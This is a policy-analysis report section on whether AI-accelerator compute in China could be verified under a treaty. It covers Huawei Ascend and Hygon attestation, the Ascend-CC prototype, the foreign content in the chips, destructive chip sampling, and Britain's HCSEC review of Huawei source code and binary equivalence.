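where $H$ is a hash and $F$ is a one-way function. The firmware derives its own keys from $S$, so changing one byte of $f$ changes all the keys. AMD's newer chips use version numbers instead of a hash, so two different programs with the same version number would share a key. But Huawei would still have to certify which key belongs to which firmware.

Huawei offers a trusted execution environment called NPU TEE for confidential computing on the accelerator. The host's operating system, drivers and AI software are outside the protected area and can't read the model or the user's data. The NPU clears its memory before it switches to another user. It also produces a measurement report with its identity and security status. Huawei says Ascend can also keep measuring important files and access rules while it runs.

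An optional feature scrambles model weights so that only a particular NPU can use them, which reduces speed by about 5%. This would make inspection harder, because an inspector watching the host would see only scrambled weights.

Huawei's description of these features names no Ascend model, so it's unclear whether NPU TEE works on the 910-series cards already in Chinese data centres or only on newer ones, such as the 950 series that Huawei scheduled for 2026 in the roadmap covered by Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Huawei also cautions that a customer's purchase may not include every feature in the white paper. The description omits the format of the report, the algorithm that signs it, the certificates that connect an NPU to Huawei's root key, how Huawei would revoke a stolen key, and which measurements a correctly working chip should return. Hygon has published code that reads its reports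 and follows the signatures to its root key, but Huawei doesn't appear to have released anything comparable for Ascend.

The white paper gives one example of a product that uses NPU TEE, Huawei's phone assistant Celia. When a request is too demanding for the phone, a cloud server handles it, and the model runs in the protected part of an Ascend NPU. The server must pass attestation before it receives any data, but this attestation is based on a TPM. A TPM report can cover the server's boot process and software, but Huawei doesn't explain whether the report also covers the NPU.

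Huawei has a workaround called Confidential Device Assignment for accelerators without their own confidential computing. The Kunpeng processor controls the connection to the accelerator and lets only one confidential virtual machine use it. The accelerator doesn't have to identify itself or encrypt anything. This may be enough for a customer worried about the host's administrators, but a Verifier would get a report about the Kunpeng processor and nothing from the accelerator that did the training.

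### Ascend-CC: trusting only the NPU

*GuardAIn*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of confidential computing on an Ascend chip. They presented it at a leading academic security conference in 2025. Huawei's internal name for the design was Ascend-CC, according to Dhar's *Personal Webpage*. All four authors did the work at Huawei's Zurich research centre, and one lists ETH Zurich as his affiliation.

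Ascend-CC is designed for a model owner, a data owner and a cloud company that don't trust each other. Most earlier designs also relied on a protected area in the host's main processor. Ascend-CC trusts only the NPU and assumes that an attacker controls the whole host. One precedent is *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, which describes experimental hardware in a Graphcore chip with its own root of trust.

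The Ascend 910A has 32 cores for AI calculations and four general-purpose cores. It also has a control processor that runs the firmware, a scheduler that assigns tasks, and a hardware security module that stores keys.

1. At start-up, the control processor checks Huawei's signature on the firmware and measures it.
2. The model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a secret key with the NPU, $K_M$ and $K_D$. The NPU sends them a signed firmware measurement, so they can refuse an old or altered version.
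3. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory and asks the NPU to run the model.
4. The NPU deletes the entries in its address tables that let the host reach this memory. If the deletion fails, the run stops.
5. The NPU checks the list of tasks, then decrypts the model and data on its general-purpose cores.
6. The AI cores run the model. The NPU encrypts the result with $K_D$ and lets the host collect it.

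If the NPU decrypted the model before cutting off the host's access, the host could copy the plaintext in between. The host could also try to collect some of the weights along with the result by instructing the NPU to write the result over the memory that holds the model. The NPU therefore records every memory region in use and rejects requests that overlap with one.

The check on the tasks is the most unusual part. The NPU receives a model as a list of tasks. Each task gives the memory address of an operator, a small program that might, for example, multiply two matrices. The host writes this list, so it could add a task that copies secret weights into the output.

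Suppose a model has three operators, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30. The model's owner computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each. A MAC is a fingerprint that depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce or check it. The owner then combines the three:

$$m = \text{MAC}_{K_M}\big(\text{MAC}_{K_M}(B_1)\,\|\,\text{MAC}_{K_M}(B_2)\,\|\,\text{MAC}_{K_M}(B_3)\big)$$

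The data's owner receives $m$ from the model's owner and the list of addresses $a$ from the host, and sends back two values:

$$P_1 = \text{MAC}_{K_D}(a), \qquad P_2 = \text{MAC}_{K_D}(m)$$

The scheduler recomputes $P_1$ from the addresses in its actual task list and stops if the values differ. The NPU then decrypts the operators and checks them against $P_2$. An extra task would change the list of addresses, and a substituted operator would fail the second check.

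This protects a customer from the host, but an inspector would learn little from it. In a treaty case, people in the inspected state would own both the model and the data, and would hold both keys. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge it, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ would prove nothing to the United States. The NPU would have to sign $m$ with its own key, and the Verifier would need a certificate for that key. Dhar and colleagues leave certificates to the cloud company, which they assume has a public-key infrastructure, but under a treaty that company would answer to the inspected state.

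Ascend-CC leaves the model's structure visible to the host, because the host's software needs it to build the task list. An inspector with access to the host might therefore learn the network's rough shape, although the model's owner can replace the layer names with random strings.

### The test on an Ascend 910A

Dhar and colleagues added about 2,000 lines of code to the firmware, driver and other software of an Ascend 910A. They ran language models of up to 13 billion parameters, close to the limit of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, and compared the models' speed with and without protection.

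| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, 50-token input | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5, 8 billion parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.028% |
| Training NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image classifier | 0.0003% |

The slowdown shrinks as models and inputs grow because encryption time grows only in proportion to the input, while the model's computation grows faster. Loading a model takes longer, by 50 to 71% for GPT-Neo, but this happens once per session and added only 0.17 seconds.

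These are good results for running a model on one chip. The training tests were small, since training even a 7-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. The prototype serves one user at a time. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, such as timing or power use, and their security analysis is an informal argument. They work for Huawei, and no outside team seems to have published an attack on the prototype or a confirmation that it is secure.

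The experiment also shows how easily Huawei can change its own firmware. The 910A accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed, so the Zurich team presumably got its version signed or used development chips with the signature check turned off. A team that wanted to falsify measurements could load modified firmware in the same way.

### From one chip to a cluster

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. For example, a run of $10^{25}$ operations would keep 10,000 Ascend 910A chips busy for about 113 days if each averaged 40% of its rated 256 trillion operations per second. The chips would exchange intermediate results throughout the run. In the most common arrangement, each chip works on different data, and the chips average their corrections to the model after every step.

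Ascend-CC can't protect traffic between chips at full speed. The link between two 910A chips carries 480 gigabits, or 60 gigabytes, per second. Encryption on the general-purpose cores peaked at 6.1 gigabytes per second and fell to about 1.6 for large blocks, which is roughly 10 to 40 times too slow. Dhar and colleagues did not try splitting a model across chips, which they conclude would require dedicated encryption hardware.

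Some of the Zurich group's ideas may have reached Huawei's products, but the evidence doesn't establish that Huawei ships the group's design. The white paper appeared about six months after the conference accepted *GuardAIn*, and the NPU TEE it describes also puts the host outside the protected area and works with unmodified AI software. Dhar lists a 2024 patent application with two of his co-authors for a confidential computing chipset. But Huawei's description of NPU TEE mentions neither Ascend-CC nor *GuardAIn*, and NPU TEE relies on an extra component that connects the NPU to a "trusted interconnection bus", whereas Ascend-CC needed no new hardware.

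For groups of chips, the white paper describes an encryption system called Unisec. Chips and servers must pass a measurement check before they join a "trusted group", whose members share a master key and derive separate keys for each session. Huawei claims speeds from hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second, which would be enough for the 910A's links. But it lists confidential computing across whole clusters as a future plan, and Forrester reports that Huawei designed the latest version of its interconnect to link more than 10,000 NPUs in one system.

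Huawei Cloud also plans a single attestation for a whole cluster. Each processor or NPU would first prove its identity and measurements to a "distributed root of trust", which would record the results in a shared set of registers. The customer would check one combined report. Huawei plans to spread the secret keys over several roots of trust, so that a fault in some of them would not compromise the rest. This is sensible protection against faults and hackers, but it would not help the United States if Huawei made all the roots of trust.

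Another approach puts the security outside the accelerator. Dhar, in *Publications*, summarises a 2024 paper with colleagues on a separate "security controller". This hardware module controls access to accelerators that have no protected area of their own and handles attestation for them. In their evaluation, it slowed workloads by 1.5 to 5% on average and scaled to 2,236 NPUs at once. The tests used older image-recognition networks and did not include training a large language model. The approach is attractive to a Verifier because a company other than Huawei could make the module.

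### What a Verifier could check on Nvidia hardware

Nvidia's confidential computing is further along than anything Huawei has documented. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The system encrypts traffic between the processors and the accelerators, and among the accelerators. A Verifier receives an Intel report on the software in the confidential virtual machine at launch and an Nvidia report on the accelerator. Each report has signatures that lead to its maker's root key, and Nvidia publishes software and reference values for checking its report.

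With good settings, protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3%. It slowed training by 10 to 13%, because the eight accelerators had to encrypt everything they sent each other. The training tests used models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters, more than 250 times the size of the language model in the Ascend-CC training test. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, and they assumed the system was secure.

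Dhar and colleagues criticise Nvidia's approach because the customer must trust the main processor and the virtual machine's operating system as well as the accelerator. But the larger system also helps a Verifier, because the accelerator's report doesn't identify the training program and the processor's report is needed to find out what software was loaded. On a Huawei server with both Kunpeng and Ascend chips, the two reports would come from the same company, so neither would be an independent check on the other.

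Outsiders can't easily inspect Nvidia's design either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study listed by IBM Research, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to examine. But the US government could ask Nvidia for the kind of information that Huawei would have no reason to give it.

### What a report on a training run would need

Attestation reports typically cover the properties of the protected environment, its manufacturer or the application it is running, according to *EnclaveX (2026)*. That is enough for a customer deciding whether to send a secret, but an AI agreement would require more. Suppose China declares that 10,000 NPUs ran an approved training program for 113 days and performed no more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Verifier would need to know which chips took part, what they ran, how much they computed, and whether the final model came from that work.

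| Content of the report | Ascend products | Ascend-CC prototype | Nvidia B200 with Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip identity | Yes, but Huawei describes no certificate chain | Yes, with certificates left to the cloud company | Yes, with signatures leading to Nvidia's root |
| Firmware measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training program | Unspecified "key files" | Order of operators, but only for holders of the secret keys | Software in the virtual machine at launch |
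| Other chips in the group | Planned for clusters | No | Not established beyond one server |
| Number of operations | Not documented | No | No |
| Weights before and after training | Not documented | Checked when loaded, but not signed for outsiders | No |

One way to fill the gaps would be for each NPU to keep a running log, much as a TCM extends its registers. At the end of each hour $j$, the NPU would compute

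$$L_j = H\big(L_{j-1}\,\|\,p\,\|\,w_j\,\|\,c_j\,\|\,g_j\big)$$

Here $p$ is the hash of the training program, $w_j$ is a hash of the current weights, $c_j$ is the total number of operations so far, and $g_j$ identifies the group of chips working together. The NPU would sign $L_j$ along with the Verifier's nonce. If the operators ran another program for a week and deleted those hours from the log, the later hashes would no longer match. The data would be manageable, since 10,000 chips reporting every hour for 113 days would produce about 27 million entries, or 27 gigabytes at one kilobyte each.

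The operation count would be the hardest entry to add. It would have to come from a counter that survives restarts and can't be reset by the training software. Current confidential computing designs tend to hide this kind of information, because detailed timing can leak secrets. Nvidia disables fine-grained timers and kernel profiling in its confidential mode, and Ascend-CC blocks profiling commands. A chip could release an hourly total without revealing much about the model, but someone would have to build that feature into the hardware or firmware.

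The hash $p$ doesn't show what the program does, so China would also have to let someone the United States trusts examine the training code, or both sides would have to agree on a standard program in advance.

Logs, even perfect ones, cover only the chips that keep them. If the data centre had another 2,000 NPUs that never answered a challenge, the declared total could be false even though all 10,000 logs were accurate. Huawei could supply the serial number of every NPU it had sold to the site, but the Verifier would then rely on Huawei's sales records as well as its signatures.

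## Foreign designs and foreign factories behind Hygon and Ascend chips

Hygon and Huawei control the keys that sign their chips' reports, but foreign companies helped design and make the chips. AMD designed the core of the first Hygon processors, and GlobalFoundries, a US-based manufacturer, made them. Many Ascend accelerators contain silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A Verifier might hope that companies in friendly countries know enough about these chips to vouch for them.

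### AMD's joint ventures

In April 2016 AMD announced a joint venture with THATIC, a Chinese company that *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) describes as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD would contribute processor designs and engineering help and earn $293 million. THATIC later became Hygon's listed parent company.

The partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC), which held the licence. The Chinese side owned 70% of a design company, which sold the chips under the Hygon name, and AMD owned 30%. AMD needed this structure because its agreements with Intel limit who may use the x86 instruction set. Because AMD owned most of HMC, it was in effect licensing the technology to itself, as WikiChip explains.

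Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, describe how the companies produced a chip:

1. AMD licensed one core design, Zen 1, to HMC, along with a suggested layout for the whole chip.
2. HMC gave the design company a floorplan, and the design company proposed changes.
3. AMD engineers working at HMC approved or rejected each change.
4. HMC ordered the silicon from GlobalFoundries and sold it to the design company.
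5. The design company packaged the chips in China and sold them there.

AMD says it briefed the US Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onwards and that no agency objected.

According to Cutress and Wilson, HMC gave Hygon floorplans but not the RTL, the editable code from which engineers generate circuits. Hygon, however, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in a 2022 reply that its engineers had worked through the entire design process on the first chip and largely mastered the core technologies. Hygon had a reason to exaggerate, because the exchange was asking whether it could manage without AMD. But it has since released several new processors, so the claim is probably at least partly true.

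According to the same reply, the licence fees were $380 million and covered graphics processors as well as CPUs. Hygon's AI accelerators therefore probably derive from American designs too.

### The 2020 tests

Bit-tech (2018) reported that Linux developers found the first Hygon chips so similar to AMD's Epyc that they only had to change the vendor and family codes. Outsiders could not easily check this because the licence restricted sales to China. Cutress and Wilson got two machines only because Hygon or its partner Sugon closed an American subsidiary and its test equipment went on sale. One machine had an 8-core chip, the Dhyana, and the other had two 32-core server chips, the Dhyana Plus.

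| | AMD Zen 1 | Hygon Dhyana | Hygon Dhyana Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core layout and cache sizes | Reference | Same | Same |
| Simple additions per clock cycle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bitwise operations per clock cycle | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Built-in AES instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Cycles to get a 32-bit random number (RDRAND) | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Cycles to get a 32-bit random seed (RDSEED) | 1,200 | 1,100 | 12,000 |

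The halved speeds applied to floating-point and multimedia instructions, while ordinary integer arithmetic was about as fast as on AMD's chips. Cutress and Wilson suspect that AMD slowed these instructions to satisfy US export rules, but AMD would not discuss the changes.

Cutress and Wilson conclude from the timings that the server chip produces lower-quality random numbers, which would endanger SM2 keys. But timing is poor evidence of randomness. A generator can be fast because its circuit is better, and Cutress and Wilson saw the same slow RDSEED on some of AMD's own chips. The secure processor that signs reports may have its own generator, which they did not test.

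### After AMD stopped helping

In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon, both joint ventures and Sugon on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist*, 2019). AMD stopped providing technical support. Hygon kept the right to use what it had already received, but Cutress and Wilson thought the ban had in effect ended the project, partly because HMC could no longer easily order from GlobalFoundries.

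Hygon's revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 2.31 billion in 2021. Its second-generation server chip, which went on sale in April 2020, had 32 cores and a 14-nanometre process, like the first. In its August 2022 listing document, Hygon said it had developed its later products by itself and that its designs had diverged from AMD's. Foreign suppliers had sold Hygon the circuits that connect its early processors to memory, expansion cards and USB devices. By 2022 Hygon had found Chinese replacements or was developing its own.

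The current generation looks much less like AMD's original. Mujtaba (2026), in *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*, reports up to 128 cores that each run four threads at once, whereas the 2020 chip ran two per core. Doubling the thread count requires substantial changes inside the core. It is less clear where Hygon has its chips made. In its listing document, Hygon warns investors that sanctions could disrupt its foundries but does not name them in that warning.

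In 2022 AMD still owned 51% of HMC, which continued to order the silicon. About 226 million yuan of the two ventures' 2021 profit belonged to AMD on paper, but they had paid nothing out. AMD's contract also gives it a licence to technology that Hygon derives from AMD's designs. Hygon tells investors that AMD is unlikely to use this right, but that the arrangement makes trade secrets harder to protect. A verifier can't assume that the licence gives AMD the design files, or that its stake gives it access to the signing keys.

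The Chinese state has much more influence over the parent company. Cutress and Wilson write that AMD owned most of THATIC, but the 2022 listing document does not list AMD among the shareholders. The largest shareholder was Sugon, which held 32.1% before the share sale. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences controls Sugon. Investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu held another 19.5%. Squire Patton Boggs' *US-EU Export Controls and Sanctions Alert* (2019) repeats the US government's description of Sugon as the majority owner, which also overstates Sugon's stake. Hygon says no single shareholder controls it.

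### Where Ascend chips come from

Huawei designed the Ascend line itself, so it has no foreign partner in AMD's position. Ascend's general-purpose cores use the instruction set of Arm, a British company, but an instruction set only defines the commands a processor accepts. Arm may not know which circuits carry out those commands, and it would know even less about Huawei's AI cores or security module.

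The foreign content is mostly in the manufacturing. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, announced in August 2025 that it had completed its initial analyses of the Ascend 910C. It found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US tightened its export controls in 2020.

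Huawei could not legally order such dies from TSMC. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million of them through front companies. *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives an analysts' estimate of nearly 3 million and names the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as the intermediary. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after one of its dies was found in a Huawei product.

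Each 910C accelerator contains two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for 1.5 million accelerators, or about 16 months of shipments at Huawei's rate in the first half of 2026. Huawei had been using the stockpile since at least 2024, so new accelerators must increasingly contain dies from elsewhere. The main alternative source is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that SMIC already makes the 910C and that Huawei is building its own factories.

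Memory has been harder to replace. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in November 2026. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but doesn't say who makes it. The Japanese site Sumahon (2026) reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027. Other Chinese companies still depend on memory from global producers. In September 2026 the Russian site CNews reported that Chinese AI chip makers had raised prices by up to 50% as this memory became more expensive. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the AI server market despite these shortages.

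### What the foreign companies could tell a Verifier

The companies differ a good deal in what they know.

| Company | What it could know | What it would not know from its role |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | The circuits of the first Hygon chips, and changes its engineers approved before June 2019 | Hygon's later designs and firmware |
| GlobalFoundries | The full layout of the first Hygon chips | What Hygon did to them after delivery |
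| TSMC | The full layout of the Ascend dies it made | The SMIC version, Huawei's firmware and its keys |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | The design of their own memory | Anything about the processor beside it |

To make a chip, a manufacturer needs the exact shape of every layer, including those in the security module. Chip designers often build the permanent boot code into these layers, so TSMC may have a copy of the first program an Ascend chip runs, which nothing else measures. TSMC would normally have to keep its customer's layout secret, but a US agency might be able to obtain it by court order or with the Taiwanese government's help.

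However, the makers add the most sensitive information later. Hygon packaged its first chips in China, and Huawei combines the TSMC dies with memory after delivery. Either company could burn secrets into the fuses at that stage. The maker adds firmware even later and can replace it at any time, so even an entirely American design made in Taiwan would not stop Hygon or Huawei from falsifying reports.

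AMD's knowledge is also dated, because AMD knows the original secure processor better than the isolation hardware in CSV3. So AMD could help the United States find weaknesses in old Hygon chips but could say little about whether a new one is trustworthy.

Foreign content can make China trust the same chip less. CSIS reports that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by US experts that such chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. If the United States could read an Ascend chip's boot code, China would have a similar fear, because the knowledge an inspector uses to check a chip also helps a spy attack it. If American officials announced that they trusted Hygon's processors because of the AMD circuits inside, China would have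 a good reason to remove those circuits.

China already has its own reasons to replace foreign designs and parts, having lost access to AMD's support and TSMC's factories, so any assurance that foreign content provides will probably shrink with each generation. Huawei's new memory, for example, comes from a supplier that Huawei won't name. An HBM stack has a logic chip at its base that passes data to and from the processor, and a maliciously designed one could in principle alter a program after the NPU had measured it. Samsung would have no obvious motive to build such a chip for Huawei, but a Verifier could not assume the same of an unnamed supplier.

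### Comparing chips with a reference sample

A Verifier could instead use foreign knowledge to check the hardware directly. A laboratory would take a chip from a Chinese data centre, strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the factory's layout file or with another chip of the same model.

A match would show that the two have the same circuits, which would rule out an extra component added to the chips in that data centre. But if the designer put a backdoor in every chip, the reference would contain it too. To find it, someone would have to work out what the reference does, which is difficult because a modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors. TechInsights' finding about the origin of the parts required much less work. Some changes are also hard to see, such as when the factory alters the chemical treatment of a few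 transistors without changing the wiring.

The Verifier would need a new reference to compare chips against for every factory and every revision. Comparing a Hygon chip with an AMD one would turn up hundreds of differences with innocent explanations, such as the SM4 circuits, and Hygon's current 128-core chip would hardly match at all. The Verifier also couldn't use the TSMC layout of an Ascend die to check one made by SMIC, because engineers have to adapt a design to each factory's process.

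The inspection destroys the chip, so the Verifier can only test a sample. Suppose a site has $N$ chips, of which $K$ have altered circuits, and the Verifier picks $n$ at random. The chance of missing every altered chip is

$$P = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For a site with 10,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $25,000 each, a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip would require the following:

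| Altered chips | Chips destroyed | Value of the destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | $0.7 million |
| 100 (1%) | 294 | $7.4 million |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,588 | $65 million |

The top row is probably the most realistic. Factories print chips from a set of masks, and a second set for a secret version would cost millions of dollars, so a cheater would have little reason to make only ten secret chips. A large hidden training run would also need many chips. Destroying a few dozen accelerators per site is affordable, and the laboratory work would probably cost far more than the chips. But the inspectors would have to pick the chips from the racks themselves, since a sample supplied by Huawei would prove nothing about the rest.

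Cheaper tests leave the chip intact. Cutress and Wilson found the slowed instructions just by running programs and timing them. Such tests can reveal differences that show up in normal use, but not a hidden function that only a secret input triggers.

Even the destructive method can't show whether Huawei kept a copy of a chip's keys. Each chip's fuses are supposed to hold different secrets, so fuses that differ from the reference aren't evidence of a problem.

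China would also have to let foreigners dissect its best processors. From the images, American companies would learn how Huawei designs its chips, and US officials would learn how far SMIC's manufacturing has advanced. China has good commercial and military reasons to protect this information.

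## Huawei's source-code review centre in the United Kingdom

Huawei has let a foreign government read the source code of its telephone and broadband equipment, though China may never let American laboratories dissect its AI chips. Source code is the text programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the instructions a processor carries out. From 2010, British engineers with security clearances examined Huawei's code at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. A board led by British intelligence later published annual reports on the results. These reports are probably the best public evidence of how much trust a Chinese company can earn this way.

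### Who paid and who gave the orders

Huawei gained a foothold in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. Other large operators also became customers, and the government negotiated safeguards with the company. The main safeguard was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010.

Huawei owned the centre, paid all its costs and employed its staff. But GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, strongly influenced who worked there and what they did. Staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance required of members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ sponsored their applications. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre in its early years, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. The agency approved each year's work programme and alone decided which products mattered to national security. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre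 (NCSC), later took over these tasks.

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee said the arrangement risked Huawei "effectively policing themselves" (ISPreview, *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit*, 2013). It also asked why the centre was only then approaching full functionality, over seven years after BT awarded the contract. The committee wanted GCHQ employees to staff the centre or, at a minimum, stronger oversight (UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013). The government chose stronger oversight. Its review concluded that a centre inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers.

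The Oversight Board first met in 2014. According to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, a GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

Each year the Board had the accountants Ernst & Young audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The first audit found only minor problems, such as Huawei's UK management setting staff bonuses without consulting the centre's managers. Huawei and GCHQ shared control over senior appointments. When Hopkins retired, Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed it. Two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed the candidates, and the successful one, David Pollington of Microsoft, travelled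 to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify the choice.

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the British government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the British could delay giving Huawei the details while they protected their networks, and they did so in 2019. An inspector in China might want the same right, given China's rules on reporting flaws to its government.

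### From sufficient to limited assurance

In its first three reports, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had met its obligations and that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Annual Report 2016* added that Huawei's code was improving but remained below industry good practice, and its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated the favourable conclusion.

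The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance" for two reasons. The centre could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei also relied on another company's software whose existing long-term support would end in 2020, although many products containing it would stay in use for longer. This software included an old operating system in which all programs share one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest.

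| Year of work | Products evaluated | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | 5 in 2014, 10 in 2015 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Individual faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

The change in 2018 probably reflects what the reviewers had learned more than any decline in Huawei's work. The centre had described many of the same engineering faults in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected. Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre only part of the source code, and did not finish supplying the rest until 2017. The Board therefore reached its most favourable conclusions before its reviewers had all the code.

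The last row comes from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, which seems to be the latest public one. The Board expected assurance to improve, mainly because a new British telecoms security law would raise the standard for every vendor.

### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the most detail on the faults. The centre compared two successive versions of Huawei's 4G base station software. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its recent improvements.

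One test was how the software used OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic. OpenSSL handles data from strangers, so hackers look for flaws in it and its developers publish regular fixes. A well-run project keeps one current copy, so it has to apply each fix only once.

| OpenSSL in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 releases | 6, of 2 releases |
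| Partial copies | 304, of 14 releases | 17, of 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | From the same 10 releases |

Huawei had clearly tidied up. But the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The reviewers also counted unsafe memory operations. The standard function memcpy copies a given number of bytes without checking that they fit. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a name and an attacker sends 200, the other 136 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may let the attacker take control. Safer versions of the function also take the size of the destination and do not write past its end. The software on a circuit board that handled outside traffic contained over 5,000 calls to safe functions of this kind and over 600 calls to unsafe ones. About 22% of its calls to functions that copy text were unsafe.

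Some function calls in the source code looked safe but were not. The code told the compiler to replace a function named SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy with plain memcpy, which discarded the size limit. A reviewer reading the call would have seen only the safe-sounding name. The Oversight Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". The developers were perhaps trying to satisfy Huawei's coding rules with as little work as possible, but the same trick could hide a deliberate weakness from a hurried reviewer.

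In 2018 the centre, with 38 staff, reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The Board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify.

The number of reported problems rose again in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, partly because the reviewers had become better at finding them. Some flaws in broadband equipment were so serious that operators had to take extraordinary measures. Huawei fixed them, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protections.

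### Binary equivalence

Binary equivalence is proof that the program running on a device was built from the source code that reviewers saw. Suppose a router's source code makes it refuse anyone who gives the wrong password. On a common type of processor, the compiler might turn the decision to refuse into a two-byte jump instruction, 75 1A in hexadecimal. If someone at the factory changed those bytes to 90 90, which tells the processor to do nothing, the router would accept any password. The source code would still look correct, so reviewers could not find the change by reading it.

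To detect it, they have to build the program themselves and compare the result with the one on the device. The binary $B$ depends on the source code $S$ and on the build environment $E$:

$$B = C(S, E)$$

Here $C$ is the compiler, and $E$ is everything else that affects the result, such as the date, folder names, settings and files left over from earlier builds. The reviewers have $S$, but their environment $E'$ may differ from the factory's, so their build $B' = C(S, E')$ can differ from $B$ even if nobody has cheated.

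Suppose $B$ and $B'$ differ in 2,002 bytes. Dates and folder names account for 2,000, and the altered jump accounts for the other two. The reviewers would have to explain every difference to find the two that matter. If they reproduced the factory's environment exactly, only those two bytes would differ, and a computer could find them immediately.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because the code from Huawei's headquarters covered only the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and its build environments. It delivered the code in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

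The centre then found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. By 2018, work on four pilot products had produced one repeatable build, for broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions that were not in use. The Oversight Board traced the problem to Huawei's build process. The virtual machines that compiled the software contained remnants of earlier builds, some compilers did not always give the same output for the same input, and parts with identical version numbers differed significantly. The NCSC came to doubt whether the exercise was worth continuing before Huawei had rebuilt the process from scratch.

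By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The Oversight Board welcomed the eight results, but the NCSC doubted they would last, because Huawei was still producing them as a special project for Britain. The 2021 report also gives a figure of eight builds and says progress was in line with expectations. The centre therefore needed about nine years to match source code to binaries for a handful of products, although Huawei was mostly cooperating.

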